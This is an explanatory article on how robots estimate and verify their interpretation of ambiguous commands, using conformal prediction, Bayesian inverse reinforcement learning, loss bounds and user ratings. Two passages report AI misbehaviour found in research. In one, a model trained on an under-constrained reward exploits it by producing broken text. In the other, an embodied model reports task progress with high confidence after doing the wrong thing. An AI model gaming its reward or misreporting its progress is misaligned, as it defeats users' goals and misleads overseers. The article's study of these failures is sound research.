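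This argument doesn't require the model's probabilities to be accurate. With a worse model, q is higher and the robot asks more often. If the model often gave the right intent very little probability, q might be 0.95, and the robot would then also ask about the 85/15 command.

The 90% is an average over all commands, including those where the robot asks, so it is a poor substitute for intent confidence. With only two listed intents, the robot can't leave out the right one when it keeps both and asks, so every error falls on a command where it acted without asking. If it asks about 60 of 100 commands and makes all 10 errors the guarantee allows, it is wrong on 10 of the 40 commands it acted on without asking, or 25%. A user who thought "90% guaranteed" described those 40 commands would trust the robot too much.

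The rate also depends on which commands happened to be in the calibration set. With 99 commands, the true rate typically differs from 90% by about three percentage points, and with 400 by about one and a half. Ren and colleagues used 400 and tightened the cutoff so that the rate would meet the target for at least 99% of possible calibration sets.

The guarantee rests on two further assumptions. The first is that new commands resemble the calibration commands. If all 99 came from one member of a household, they provide little evidence about another who uses "good" to mean "quiet". A change in phrasing can also matter a lot. In experiments by Arumugam and colleagues, a network trained on broad commands such as "go to the green room" was right 88% of the time on new broad commands, but only 14% of the time on step-by-step directions such as "go three down, four over, two up". A cutoff chosen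 using the broad commands would be useless for the step-by-step directions.

The second assumption is that the right intent is on the list, since a cutoff can only choose among listed intents. KnowNo's option E covers a missing intent only if the model gives that option enough probability to pass the cutoff. The robot also needs the user to answer truthfully when it asks.

### KnowNo's results

Ren and colleagues tested KnowNo in 2023, mostly with Google's PaLM-2L language model. In simulation, an arm moved blocks and bowls following vague instructions. Some didn't give an exact number ("a few blocks"), and some left out a preference, such as which side of the green bowl the person wanted a block on. They ran 200 trials per method in each of three settings, with a target of 85%. KnowNo stayed closest to the target overall, while the other methods strayed further from it as the instructions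 became more ambiguous.

An alternative method, Simple Set, uses the same probabilities without calibration. It adds options from most to least probable until their probabilities add up to a chosen threshold. For two tests on real robots, the researchers set that threshold so that Simple Set and the calibrated method planned equally well in simulation, then compared how often the robot asked for help with each. In one test, an arm sorted toy food for a simulated person whose preferences were only partly known. In the other, a mobile robot handled objects in an office kitchen.

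| Test | Method | Correct plan | Task completed | Trials with a request for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting food (target 75%) | KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 92% |
| | Simple Set | 76% | 72% | 100% |
| | No help | 41% | 38% | 0% |
| Kitchen (target 85%) | KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% |
| | Simple Set | 87% | 75% | 81% |
| | No help | 62% | 51% | 0% |

Asking for help made a large difference, but KnowNo's advantage over Simple Set was modest. In the sorting test, KnowNo asked for help in four fewer trials than Simple Set, out of 50 for each method. KnowNo reached its sorting target by asking in nearly every trial. In the kitchen, the robot had a correct plan in 87% of trials but completed the task in only 76%. KnowNo's guarantee covers only the choice of plan and assumes that the robot can carry it out.

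Switching to GPT-3.5, a poorly suited model, for the kitchen plans increased how often the robot had to ask for help from 67% of cases to 86%. Despite the model's bias toward options D and E, 87% of the plans were still correct.

Sorting three items takes several decisions, and an error rate that is acceptable for one decision can be too high over the whole task. A robot that is right 90% of the time at each of five independent steps gets all five right only 59% of the time. The sorting steps also depend on each other, because each choice changes what the robot faces next. KnowNo therefore calibrates on whole sequences, so that its guarantee covers the complete task. For each calibration task, it calculates the score from the lowest probability the model gave to the right option at any step. Labeling 400 examples took about an hour and a half for single decisions and four hours for sequences.

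### Later work on when to ask

*AmbiK* (Ivanova, Bakaeva and colleagues, 2025) is a harder test, made of 1,000 pairs of kitchen commands. One command in each pair is clear ("pour it into a ceramic mug") and the other is ambiguous ("pour it into a mug", when the counter has both a ceramic and a glass mug). The researchers also separated commands by whether the user would welcome a question. A robot should always ask about a personal preference, such as which mug to use, but it shouldn't ask which appliance to use for toasting bread.

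KnowNo and two other conformal methods did poorly on this test, and the researchers concluded that a language model's raw probabilities are probably a poor measure of uncertainty. The result is consistent with KnowNo's guarantee, which concerns how often the right option stays on the list. A robot can meet that target while asking about the toaster and guessing about the mug. The tests used GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 and Llama 3, so newer models may do better.

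*CoFineLLM* (2025) trains the language model to leave fewer options above the conformal prediction cutoff, so that the robot asks fewer questions. In its experiments, this produced shorter lists and fewer requests for help than the alternatives.

If a user asks for a soda and both Coke and Sprite are on the table, the version of KnowNo that allows several acceptable answers needs only one of them on its list, so it may pick a drink without asking. Yuan and colleagues use a stricter score that penalizes leaving out any suitable option, which makes the robot more likely to ask about both drinks than to guess at an unstated preference. Which rule is better depends on whether the user cares which drink they get, and the command alone may not reveal that.

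### Confidence in current robot models

Many newer robots don't choose an interpretation in a separate step. A vision-language-action model takes in camera images and a command and produces movements directly, so its confidence estimate is usually about whether the robot will complete the task. Zollo and Zemel studied four such models in simulation. The models build each movement from a fixed set of numbered options, much as a language model builds a sentence from words, and the researchers averaged the probabilities of the chosen options to estimate confidence. They mainly used the estimate from before the first movement, when a warning is most useful.

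They also tested the effect of rewording. "Pick up the coffee cup" and "grab the mug" can ask for the same thing, but a model may report different confidence for each. They had a language model write several versions of each command and averaged the robot's confidence over them, though the robot still acted on the original wording. Averaging reduced calibration error consistently across models and tasks, so part of the error had come from the choice of words.

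Averaging a model's confidence over rewordings of a command can't remove an error they all share. If "take the good route", "use the good road" and "go the good way" each make the model 90% confident in the fast route, the average is still 90%, even if the user wants the route with little traffic. Including rewordings that spell out different possible meanings would be more informative about intent, but this method uses only ones that keep the meaning the same.

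Zollo and Zemel also found that a model can be overconfident about one part of a robot's movement and underconfident about another, perhaps because nearly every training demonstration opens or closes the gripper while few rotate the wrist. They therefore applied Platt scaling to each part separately.

This approach needs a model that assigns probabilities to its movements, which many of the newest robot models don't do. They use flow matching, which starts from random numbers and gradually shapes them into a movement. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (Römer, Seeliger and colleagues, 2026) instead compares a small group of models trained on the same data. The more the models differ in how they shape the movement, the less the robot should trust that movement. This method detected failures with an overall accuracy eight percentage points higher than that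 of earlier methods.

The method deliberately measures gaps in what the models have learned and excludes uncertainty that more training data wouldn't remove. An ambiguous command can produce this excluded kind of uncertainty. If every model in the group has learned that "the good route" means the fast one half the time and the quiet one the other half, their predictions match, so the disagreement score stays low. A robot using this score could therefore fail to ask about ambiguous commands.

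The broadest recent test, *EmbodiedMonitor* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), had eight multimodal models, including versions of GPT-6.1, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek, each carry out 100 tasks in simulated homes. The models repeatedly stated what they had achieved, what their last action had changed and whether they would finish the task, and gave a confidence for each statement. The simulator sometimes made an action fail or made the robot drop something.

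All eight models were generally overconfident about their progress and the final result. When they judged what their last action had changed, expected calibration error ranged from 5.6% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 30.3% for DeepSeek. In one run, a model told to eat bread ate an eggplant and reported progress with 96% confidence. A clarifying question wouldn't have helped, because the command was clear and the model had lost track of what it was holding.

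The confidence values still contained useful information. Yang and colleagues measured this with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct statement has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 50% is no better than guessing, and the results ranged from 53% to 93% across models and types of statement. A correction similar to Platt scaling reduced calibration error for every model and type of statement.

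The lowest error after correction was 0.03%, for Gemini's judgments of what its last action had changed. Gemini's AUROC on them was only 53%, and the correction had moved all its confidence values into a narrow range that matched its average accuracy. An operator could rely on the average, but could barely tell which judgments to check.

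## Checking an interpretation with inverse reinforcement learning

Probabilities calculated from a command depend on its wording, but the user's own behavior provides separate evidence. If the delivery robot has interpreted "the good route" as "fast", it can watch which route the user takes when traveling in person. Someone who wants speed will usually take A, and someone who wants to avoid traffic will usually take C. Inverse reinforcement learning can use this evidence to check a reward function the robot has already chosen, by comparing how well each listed intent predicts what the user did.

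### Bayesian IRL on a short list

Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), treated a person's actions as evidence for updating the probabilities of different reward functions. With a short intent list, the method has four steps:

1. Give each intent a prior, which is its probability before the robot has seen any demonstrations.
2. Calculate each intent's likelihood, which is the probability that a user with that intent would make the observed choice. The noisy-choice formula supplies this number.
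3. Multiply each prior by its likelihood.
4. Divide each product by the sum of the products, so that the results add up to 1. These results are the posterior.

Suppose the delivery robot initially assigns 50% probability to each intent, β is 1, and the user takes route A. A user who wants "fast" takes this route 66.5% of the time, and one who wants "low traffic" takes it 9.0% of the time. Multiplying each by the 50% prior gives 0.333 and 0.045, so the posterior probability of "fast" is 0.333 / (0.333 + 0.045), or 88.1%.

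Each choice of A multiplies the odds in favor of "fast" by about 7.4, the ratio of the two likelihoods. A second choice of A raises the probability of "fast" to 98.2%, and a third raises it to 99.75%. A choice of C cancels one choice of A, while a choice of B leaves the odds unchanged because both kinds of user choose B 24.5% of the time.

The prior can also come from the command. If a language model assigns "fast" a probability of 60% and the user then chooses A once, the probability rises to 91.7%. If the model assigns "fast" 85% and the user then chooses C, the probability falls to 43.4%, and the robot should switch to "low traffic".

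In a task with several steps, the value of a choice includes what it leads to. Ramachandran and Amir therefore replace the reward in the noisy-choice formula with Q*(s, a), the total discounted reward from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards:

P(choices | R) = product over all observed choices of [ exp(β·Q*(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(β·Q*(s, b)) ]

Multiplying the likelihoods assumes that the choices are independent once the reward function is fixed. Ramachandran and Amir justify this by assuming that the person follows one unchanging rule and isn't exploring. Real demonstrations can violate the independence assumption. If a user takes route A three times during a week when they keep running late for work, the formula treats the trips as three independent pieces of evidence, although all three may have the same temporary cause.

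The 99.75% is therefore correct for a population in which half the users have each intent and all of them choose routes as the formula with β = 1 describes. In that population, 99.75% of users who take A three times in a row want "fast". If users are less consistent and their β is really 0.5, the figure is only 95.3%. The robot would then estimate its chance of error at 0.25% when the real chance is almost 5%.

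### Sampling when there is no short list

Ramachandran and Amir allow a separate reward for every state instead of using an intent list, so there are infinitely many candidate reward functions. The prior then describes which kinds are plausible. They suggest a uniform prior when nothing is known, a prior concentrated near zero when most states probably don't matter, and one with peaks at both extremes when a few goal states should stand out.

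With infinitely many candidates, a computer can't calculate every product and add them up. Ramachandran and Amir instead draw samples from the posterior with Markov chain Monte Carlo, a method that wanders among the candidates and visits the probable ones more often. Their version, PolicyWalk, works as follows:

1. Start with a random reward function and find the best policy for it.
2. Pick a neighboring reward function, which differs slightly from the current one.
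3. Check whether the current policy is still the best one. If it isn't, update it, which usually takes only a few steps of calculation.
4. Compare the two functions' products of prior and likelihood. If the neighbor's product is higher, move there. If it is lower, move with a probability equal to the neighbor's product divided by the current one.
5. Record the current position and repeat from step 2.

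The two-intent example shows why this works. After one choice of A, the program always accepts a move from "low traffic" to "fast", but accepts the reverse move only 13.5% of the time. In the long run it spends 88.1% of its steps at "fast", which equals the posterior probability of "fast". The program never has to compute the sum of all the products, because each move depends only on the ratio of two of them.

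Ramachandran and Amir tested their method on random MDPs with 10 to 1,000 states, using two kinds of imperfect simulated demonstrator. One had stopped learning shortly before it found the best policy, and the other planned only a limited number of steps ahead. The method recovered the reward functions more accurately than Ng and Russell's original algorithm, and the resulting policies lost less reward.

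### Which ambiguities affect the robot's behavior

More demonstrations don't always single out one reward function. Ng and Russell described the complete set of reward functions that make a given policy optimal. Oh, in the lecture *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derives their condition from the definition of an optimal policy: in every state, the policy's action must lead to at least as much future value as any other action. When rewards depend only on the state, the condition is

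(T_π − T_a)(I − γT_π)⁻¹ R ≥ 0, for every action a

Here R is the list of rewards, T_π and T_a are tables of transition probabilities under the policy and under action a, and I is the identity matrix. The product (I − γT_π)⁻¹R is the policy's value in each state. Because the condition is a set of linear inequalities, any positive multiple of a solution is also a solution.

For the delivery robot, the condition for route A to be optimal is simply that its reward is at least as high as the rewards of B and C. The reward functions that satisfy this don't all have the same consequences for a user who wants "fast":

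| Rewards for A, B and C | What a robot maximizing them does | Loss for a user who wants "fast" |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 0 | Takes A | 0 |
| 200, 100, 0 | Takes A | 0 |
| 2, 0, 1 | Takes A, or C if A is closed | 0, or 1 if A is closed |
| 2, 2, 0 | Takes A or B | Up to 1 |
| 0, 0, 0 | Takes any route | Up to 2 |

The difference in scale between the first two rows is harmless once the robot has settled on a reward function. Ties are a problem because the robot may break them in a way the user dislikes. The third row is harmless until conditions change, but a robot that has only seen trips with all three routes open may have no warning that its reward function will then be wrong.

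A user's mistakes can help the robot learn whether B or C comes second, which it could never learn if the user always took the best route. A user who follows the noisy-choice model with rewards of 2, 1 and 0 takes B more than twice as often as C, and the reverse is true with rewards of 2, 0 and 1. With enough trips, the robot can distinguish between the two sets of rewards.

In tasks with several steps, some ambiguity remains even then. In 2021 Cao, Cohen and Szpruch described exactly which reward functions produce the same noisy behavior in a given environment. They showed that a robot can learn more from demonstrations under two different discount factors or in sufficiently different environments.

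The doughnut truck example shows why the environment matters. Suppose the robot doesn't know whether the owner regards a capture as worth −1000 or −2000. At a 2% risk of capture, the short road is clearly better under either penalty, so the robot learns almost nothing from watching the owner take it. At an 8% risk, the better road depends on the penalty, so the owner's choice helps the robot tell which penalty is right. With β = 0.05, which suits rewards in the hundreds, seeing the owner choose the safe road once raises the robot's probability for the −2000 penalty from 50% to 84%.

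Recent work tries to apply what a robot has learned to new surroundings. *GIFT* (2026) uses a language model to infer the intent behind a person's demonstrations, then matches new objects to the training objects that play the same role for that intent, without changing the learned reward function. This can help a robot generalize, but the result depends on whether the language model inferred the right intent. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calculates confidence regions around the parameters of a reward function.

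### From probability to policy loss

The probability of the top intent is a poor measure of risk by itself, partly because it depends on how finely the engineer divides the list of intents. Suppose the engineer replaces "fast" with ten nearly identical versions that split its 50% prior equally. After one choice of A, each version has a probability of about 8.8%, and "low traffic" has 11.9%. "Low traffic" is the most probable single intent, so a robot that follows the top intent takes C, although the probability that A is the best route is still 88.1%.

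The top probability also leaves out the cost of being wrong. Policy loss includes it. For a policy π and a reward function R, the loss is

loss(π, R) = (value of the best policy under R) − (value of π under R)

If the robot takes A, its loss is 0 when the user wants "fast" and 2 when the user wants "low traffic". The robot doesn't know which loss applies, but the posterior assigns a probability to each.

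The robot can summarize these losses by averaging them. Ramachandran and Amir proved that the policy with the lowest average loss is the best policy for the average reward function. After one choice of A, the average rewards are 1.76 for route A, 1 for B and 0.24 for C, so the robot should take A. Splitting "fast" into ten versions doesn't affect this rule.

Another summary is value-at-risk, a measure borrowed from finance. The 95% value-at-risk is the smallest number that the loss stays at or below with a probability of at least 95%. The table shows both summaries for a robot that takes route A:

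| Times the user has chosen A | Probability of "fast" | Average loss | Loss not exceeded with 95% probability | Loss not exceeded with 99% probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.00 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 88.1% | 0.24 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 98.2% | 0.04 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | 99.75% | 0.005 | 0 | 0 |

Route A's 95% figure drops from 2 to 0 when the probability of "low traffic" falls below 5%. After one demonstration, it is still 2, while route B's is 1 because B has a loss of 1 whichever intent is right. A robot that minimizes the 95% figure would choose B to avoid the worst outcome, even though A is still much better on average.

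The 0 after two demonstrations means that, given the two listed intents, equal priors and β = 1, route A is the best route with at least 95% probability. The robot still has a 1.8% chance of losing 2, and the 95% figure would be 0 even if the possible loss were 2,000. Where rare errors are disastrous, an engineer can use conditional value-at-risk, which averages the worst 5% of outcomes. After two demonstrations, that average is 0.72.

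### Bounds from sampled reward functions

When the robot has samples instead of a short list, it can estimate value-at-risk from them. Brown and Niekum (2017), in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave a procedure for this:

1. Draw N reward functions from the posterior. Scale each one so that the absolute values of its weights add up to 1, since otherwise multiplying the rewards would make the loss arbitrarily large.
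2. For each function, find the best policy and calculate how much the robot's policy loses by comparison.
3. Sort the losses from smallest to largest.
4. For a 95% value-at-risk, take a loss slightly above the 95% position, to allow for having a limited number of samples.

With 1,000 samples, the formula selects the 961st loss instead of the 950th, which gives 95% confidence that the true value-at-risk is no higher than that loss. The margin covers only sampling error, not a wrong prior or β.

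Brown and Niekum tested the bound on 200 random grid worlds, each nine squares by nine, with eight types of terrain. A move went in the intended direction 70% of the time. The simulated demonstrator knew the true terrain costs, and the robot had to infer them. For one comparison with an earlier theoretical bound by Syed and Schapire, the robot used a policy from an older learning algorithm:

| Demonstrations | Brown and Niekum's 95% bound | Syed and Schapire's bound |
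|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.94 | 142.59 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 63.77 |
| 9 | 0.13 | 47.53 |

Brown and Niekum's bound was at least as high as the true loss in 98% of cases. The older bound was never too low, but it was useless at these sample sizes because it exceeded the largest possible loss. That maximum is 20, since rewards in these worlds lie between −1 and 1 and the discount factor is 0.9. The older method would need 23,146 demonstrations to lower its bound to 0.94, which the new method reached with one.

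A driving simulation tested whether the bound could rank policies. The robot saw one 100-step demonstration in which the driver changed lanes at random but never hit a car or left the road. It then evaluated three policies. One drove safely and preferred the right lane, one stayed on the road but ignored other cars, and one deliberately tried to hit them. The bounds on their losses were 0.85, 1.09 and 2.44, which ranked them correctly. A simpler method, which compares how often the demonstrator and each policy were in each lane or in a collision, ranked the safe policy last because its preference for the right lane made it look less like the demonstration than the policies that caused crashes.

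These results depended on a suitable β. When the demonstrator acted at random 20% of the time, bounds calculated with β above 1 and up to 10 were highly accurate. With β = 50, the robot treated the random actions as deliberate and often underestimated its loss. Brown and Niekum left choosing β for a particular person to later work.

### When the robot has seen enough

A robot can use the same bound to decide when to stop asking for demonstrations. Trinh, Chen and Brown (2022), in *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call the demonstrations sufficient when the robot is, for example, 95% confident that its loss is no more than a limit set by the user. Users can't easily set a limit in reward units, so the researchers divide the loss by the loss of a policy that acts at random:

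normalized loss = (best value − robot's value) / (best value − random policy's value)

A result of 0 means the robot does as well as possible, and 1 means it does no better than chance. For the delivery robot, choosing at random among the three routes has an average value of 1. If the user wants "low traffic" and the robot takes A, the normalized loss is (2 − 0) / (2 − 1) = 2, twice the loss from choosing at random. With a limit of 0.3 and 95% confidence, the robot would ask for another demonstration after one choice of A and stop after two.

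Trinh and colleagues compared this rule with two simpler ones in four simulated environments. Under the convergence rule, the robot stops collecting demonstrations when several in a row have left its policy unchanged. Under the held-out rule, it sets some demonstrations aside and stops when its policy matches all of them. Convergence can be misleading. If the delivery robot has settled on "fast" and its user takes B three times, the robot's policy doesn't change, but the probability of "fast" is still 50%.

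In the simulations, the convergence rule was significantly less accurate than the loss bound at recognizing when the robot had learned enough. The held-out rule was about as accurate as the loss bound but needed more demonstrations. The loss bound's accuracy stayed above 95% until about 30% of the demonstrations were suboptimal, although the rate at which it wrongly declared that the robot had learned enough passed 5% once about 20% were.

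The researchers then tested the rules with 11 people, who demonstrated a grid task and a driving task online. Participants either received a reward function or designed their own. After the robot signaled that it had enough demonstrations, participants rated from 1 to 5 how well its policy matched their demonstrations and intentions.

| Stopping rule | States demonstrated (grid, driving) | Average rating (grid, driving) |
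|---|---|---|
| Loss bound | 22%, 25% | 4.31, 4.15 |
| Convergence | 45%, 69% | 3.47, 3.00 |
| Held-out demonstrations | 64%, 60% | 4.00, 4.00 |

The reduction in demonstrations was statistically significant, but the differences in ratings were not. People needed to give over 60% fewer demonstrations than the simulated demonstrators, perhaps because they chose more informative ones. They made mistakes in 14% of their demonstrations in the grid task and 8% in the driving task, sometimes while following a reward function they had designed.

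In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) applied Bayesian IRL to language models and found a similar need for enough evidence. They inferred a reward function from pairs of texts, one written by a model before it was trained to avoid toxic language and one written after. They processed the pairs in five rounds, using the posterior from each round as the prior for the next. A toxicity classifier had supplied the original reward, so they could compare the inferred reward with the true one.

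They then trained a model on the inferred reward. After the first round, many candidate rewards still fitted the evidence, and the model trained on that round's reward learned to avoid toxic words by producing repetitive or broken text. Training on the rewards from later rounds reduced toxicity about as much as training on the true reward did. A robot that optimizes an interpretation after too few demonstrations could likewise exploit errors that the evidence has not yet ruled out.

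### Choosing which demonstration to request

A robot can often save its user time by asking for a demonstration in a particular situation. *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) proposed requesting demonstrations in the states where the value-at-risk of the robot's policy loss is highest. When Trinh and colleagues added this rule to their method, the robot needed demonstrations in about 13% fewer states, without becoming less accurate.

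In *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025) point out a weakness in this rule: a high loss from some starting point may come from a bad decision much later on the route, and a demonstration of that later decision would be more useful. In their method, the robot asks for the demonstration that it expects will teach it the most about where its own policy goes wrong.

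By design, the method ignores uncertainty that wouldn't change the robot's actions. If one action is worth either 5 or 7 and the only alternative is worth 1, the first action is better either way, so the robot doesn't need to ask which value is right. An engineer who wants to understand the user's preferences for their own sake would still ask, and Bajgar and colleagues provide a separate method for that.

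In simulated grids with two possible starting points, a version of their method that gives more weight to frequently visited states reached zero true loss within 50 requests, ahead of the value-at-risk rule. In grids where the robot could start anywhere, the value-at-risk rule did about as well as theirs. All the tests assumed that the robot knew β.

Bajgar and colleagues also proved the first guarantee of this kind for demonstrators who make mistakes. It gives an upper limit on the average number of demonstrations a robot needs before its loss is acceptably low with a chosen probability. This limit is much higher than necessary. For the delivery robot's two equally likely intents, with β = 1, a maximum loss of 1 and 95% confidence, the formula gives about 10,000 demonstrations, but two choices of A are enough in the calculation above.

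### Testing the robot's reward function with questions

A robot can check its interpretation using demonstrations, and a person can check it by questioning the robot. *Value Alignment Verification* (Brown, Schneider and colleagues, 2020) compares this questioning to a driving test, with a few questions that separate robots whose behavior would suit the person from those whose behavior wouldn't. The paper defines a robot as exactly aligned if every policy that is optimal under the robot's reward function is also optimal under the person's. This excludes reward functions that fit the person's behavior only because of a tie, such as one that scores every route 0.

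If a user wants route A, it is enough to ask whether the robot prefers A to B and whether it prefers A to C. A robot with rewards of 2, 1 and 0 for A, B and C passes, as does one with 200, 100 and 0. Robots with tied rewards fail. The test covers only the situation with all three routes open, so a robot with rewards of 2, 0 and 1 also passes, although it would take the wrong route if A were closed.

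The general method turns each difference between a good and a bad action into an inequality that the robot's reward function must satisfy, then removes the redundant inequalities. In a small grid world with a goal, ordinary ground and water, two questions were enough. One checked whether the robot would rather reach the goal than keep walking, and the other checked whether it would rather walk on the ground than enter the water.

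These proofs assume that the robot consistently maximizes its reward function and describes the world with the same features that the person uses. If the tester can only watch individual actions, exact verification is impossible, because the robot might act differently the next time it is in the same state.

Brown and colleagues also proved that two test environments can be enough to verify approximate alignment across infinitely many environments that share the same states and human reward function. The result is mainly theoretical because the tester must know that reward function, be able to build any environment, and see the robot's whole policy in each one. But it shows that checking a reward function can take far fewer questions than learning one.

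For people who can't write down their reward function, the researchers built tests from preferences. In a driving simulation, a simulated person with a known reward function compared pairs of trajectories, and a program turned the answers into a test. The best tests classified every robot reward function correctly, and one of them needed only six of the original 100 comparisons. Short tests matter because human judgments of robot behavior are costly and sparse, as *No Free Checker* (2026) notes in a survey of about 150 works on checking robots.

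In a pilot study with real people's preferences, the resulting test was right only 72% of the time. The people judged the trajectories from images, and their preferences didn't have to follow any formula based on the robot's features. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), which studies coding agents, notes that people often can't state everything they expect until they see an example that violates it. A test built from a user's earlier answers can therefore miss a requirement that the user hasn't thought of yet.

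## Using user ratings to revise confidence

After the user has taken route A three times, the delivery robot puts the odds that "fast" is the right interpretation at 403 to 1, a probability of 99.75%. Suppose the robot then makes ten deliveries by route A and the user is satisfied with only four. The user is rating the robot's own trips, whereas the demonstrations showed how the user travels in person, and people may want something different from a robot carrying their parcels.

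Ratings can also cover tasks that the user can't demonstrate. *Distance Minimization for Reward Learning from Scored Trajectories* (Burchfiel, Tomasi and Parr, 2016) points out that many tasks, such as athletics and cooking, are easier to judge than to perform. Learning from demonstrations generally requires a nearly optimal demonstrator, but a judge can score any run, good or bad, including the robot's own. Ratings are also absolute, so a user can tell the robot that two runs were both bad. *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning* (White, Wu and colleagues, 2023) notes that a user who only compares the two runs can't convey this.

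### Revising the odds after ten ratings

To use the ratings, the robot needs two rates, which are how often the user would call a run satisfactory if the robot's interpretation were right and how often if it were wrong. Suppose these are 90% and 40%. The second rate is above zero because a user who wanted the quiet route is sometimes satisfied when the parcel arrives early.

Each satisfactory rating then multiplies the odds by 0.9 / 0.4 = 2.25, and each unsatisfactory one multiplies them by 0.1 / 0.6 = 1/6. After four satisfactory ratings and six unsatisfactory ones, the odds are

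403 × 2.25⁴ × (1/6)⁶ = 403 × 25.6 / 46,656 = 0.22

Odds of 0.22 to 1 correspond to a probability of about 18%, so "low traffic" is now the better guess. The complaints lower the odds so much because they should be rare when the interpretation is right. A robot with the right interpretation would get exactly four satisfactory ratings in about one in every 7,000 sets of ten runs, compared with about one in every four sets for a robot with the wrong interpretation.

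The calculation only shifts probability between intents already on the list. Researchers have also used ratings to work out a new reward function from what happened during each run.

### Learning rewards from scored runs

El Asri, Geist and colleagues (2016), in *Score-based Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, treat a score as a noisy total of the rewards collected during a run. The inputs are a set of runs, one score for each, and a list of features that describe every state. The model is

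score = Σₜ γᵗ · (w₁·f₁(sₜ) + w₂·f₂(sₜ) + …) + error

Here f₁ and f₂ are features of the state at step t, w₁ and w₂ are their unknown weights, and the errors average to zero. Linear regression finds the weights that bring the predicted scores closest to the real ones. The resulting reward function also predicts scores for runs nobody has rated.

For example, suppose a trip over two blocks of main road and one block of back street scores −4, and a trip over one block of main road and two of back street scores −5. Ignoring discounting, the only rewards that fit both scores are −1 for each block of main road and −2 for each block of back street. When there are more trips and their scores are inconsistent, no rewards fit every score exactly, so the regression finds the closest fit.

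El Asri and colleagues tested the method on random simulated problems with 100 states. The runs came from a policy that chose actions at random, and the scores included noise and rounding. The learned policy's error fell toward zero as the number of scored runs rose from 100 to 1,000. They also tested two standard IRL methods on runs without scores. With 500 runs, one matched the score-based method only if the demonstrator acted optimally in about 80% of states, and the other needed about 55%. Scores are therefore most useful when good demonstrations are scarce.

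The researchers then applied the method to a spoken dialogue system that schedules appointments. Users had rated conversations with a real system on a scale from 1 to 10. A model fitted to those ratings scored simulated conversations, and the method learned a reward function from these scores.

| Result in simulation | Hand-written policy | Policy learned from 1,500 scored conversations |
|---|---|---|
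| Predicted user rating | 8.27 | 8.45 |
| Turns per conversation | 6.5 | 4.8 |
| Task completion (value of the agreed time slot) | 0.88 | 0.79 |

The learned policy raised the predicted rating by settling on a somewhat worse appointment sooner. El Asri and colleagues consider this a better compromise, since long conversations are known to annoy users. But the 8.45 rating is a prediction from the model that supplied the scores, so we can't tell from it whether users would have accepted the worse appointments.

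Burchfiel and colleagues studied the same kind of regression and calculated how much scoring errors can worsen the learned policy. If δ is the judge's largest scoring error and ε is the regression's largest error in reproducing the scores, the policy loss is at most 2(δ + ε). This holds if the scored runs are varied enough to span both the learned policy's typical behavior and the best policy's. Rounding to whole stars can add up to half a star to δ. An engineer can calculate ε, but calculating δ would require the scores a perfect judge would have given.

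In one experiment, a simulated judge scored random routes across a satellite image divided into 1,350 squares, with rewards ranging from 10 for road to −10 for trees. After 30 routes scored on a five-level scale, the policy learned from them achieved more than 80% of the best possible value on average. When random errors changed each score by up to 100%, the policy still reached almost 80% after nine routes. Random errors tend to cancel out, but a real judge's errors may all go in the same direction.

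### Choosing which runs to have rated

Rating every run would take a lot of the user's time. In *Active Reward Learning*, Daniel, Viering and colleagues (2014) had a robot practice grasping and asked an expert to rate only some of its attempts. A learned model predicted the ratings for the rest. Burchfiel and colleagues note that this model scores whole runs rather than individual states. The robot then searched directly for behavior with a high predicted score. What it learned carried over to a similar grasping task.

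In a longer version of the work, *Active Reward Learning with a Novel Acquisition Function*, Daniel, Kroemer and colleagues (2015) used a Gaussian process for the predictions. This statistical model gives each unrated attempt an expected score and a margin of error, which is wider for attempts unlike any that the expert has rated. They also proposed a rule for requesting the ratings expected to change the robot's policy most, and tested it on a real robot that had to swing up a pendulum.

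A robot can use the margins to decide whether to try something else. Suppose the delivery robot predicts a score of 8 for route A, with a standard deviation of 0.5, and a score of 5 for the rarely used route C, with a standard deviation of 3. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the chance that the user would rate C higher is 16%. The robot would learn more from one trial delivery by route C than from another by route A.

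### Ratings as ordered categories

A rating such as "good" has no obvious numerical value. White and colleagues therefore estimate where each user draws the line between categories. Their method works as follows:

1. A neural network predicts a reward for each moment of a short video clip and adds these up.
2. The program rescales the totals so that the lowest among the rated clips is 0 and the highest is 1. Call a clip's rescaled total R.
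3. It divides the range from 0 to 1 into one interval for each category. Category i runs from Bᵢ to Bᵢ₊₁.
4. It calculates the probability that the user would put the clip in each category:

P(category i) ∝ exp(−k · (R − Bᵢ) · (R − Bᵢ₊₁))

5. It adjusts the network to make the user's actual ratings as probable as possible.

With two categories and a boundary at 0.5, a clip with R = 0.6 has a 73% chance of a "good" rating if k = 10 and a 95% chance if k = 30. The constant k therefore works much like β in the noisy-choice model.

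The program sets the boundaries to match the proportions in each user's ratings. If a user calls eight clips out of ten "good", the boundary goes between the second- and third-lowest totals. This stops the program from treating a generous user's "good" and a strict user's "good" the same. However, the program can't distinguish a generous user from one who happened to see eight good clips.

White and colleagues tested the method in 2023 with 20 people who trained simulated walking, swimming and hopping bodies. Each participant spent 30 minutes rating single clips as good or bad and 30 minutes choosing between two clips. Training with ratings worked about as well as training with comparisons, or better, and participants found rating less demanding. They gave about 14.0 ratings or 8.7 comparisons per minute, but because each comparison involves two clips, they got through more clips per minute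 when comparing.

Later work has mostly changed how the network learns from the categories. *Multi-Task Reward Learning from Human Ratings* (2025) argues that the 2023 training method ignores the order of the categories, so that mistaking a 3 for a 4 counts as much as mistaking it for a 1. This objection seems somewhat overstated, because in White and colleagues' formula a category becomes less probable as R moves away from the middle of its interval. *Human-Inspired Multi-Level Reinforcement Learning* (2025) learns a reward function from the ratings and also uses them to push the robot's policy away from badly rated runs.

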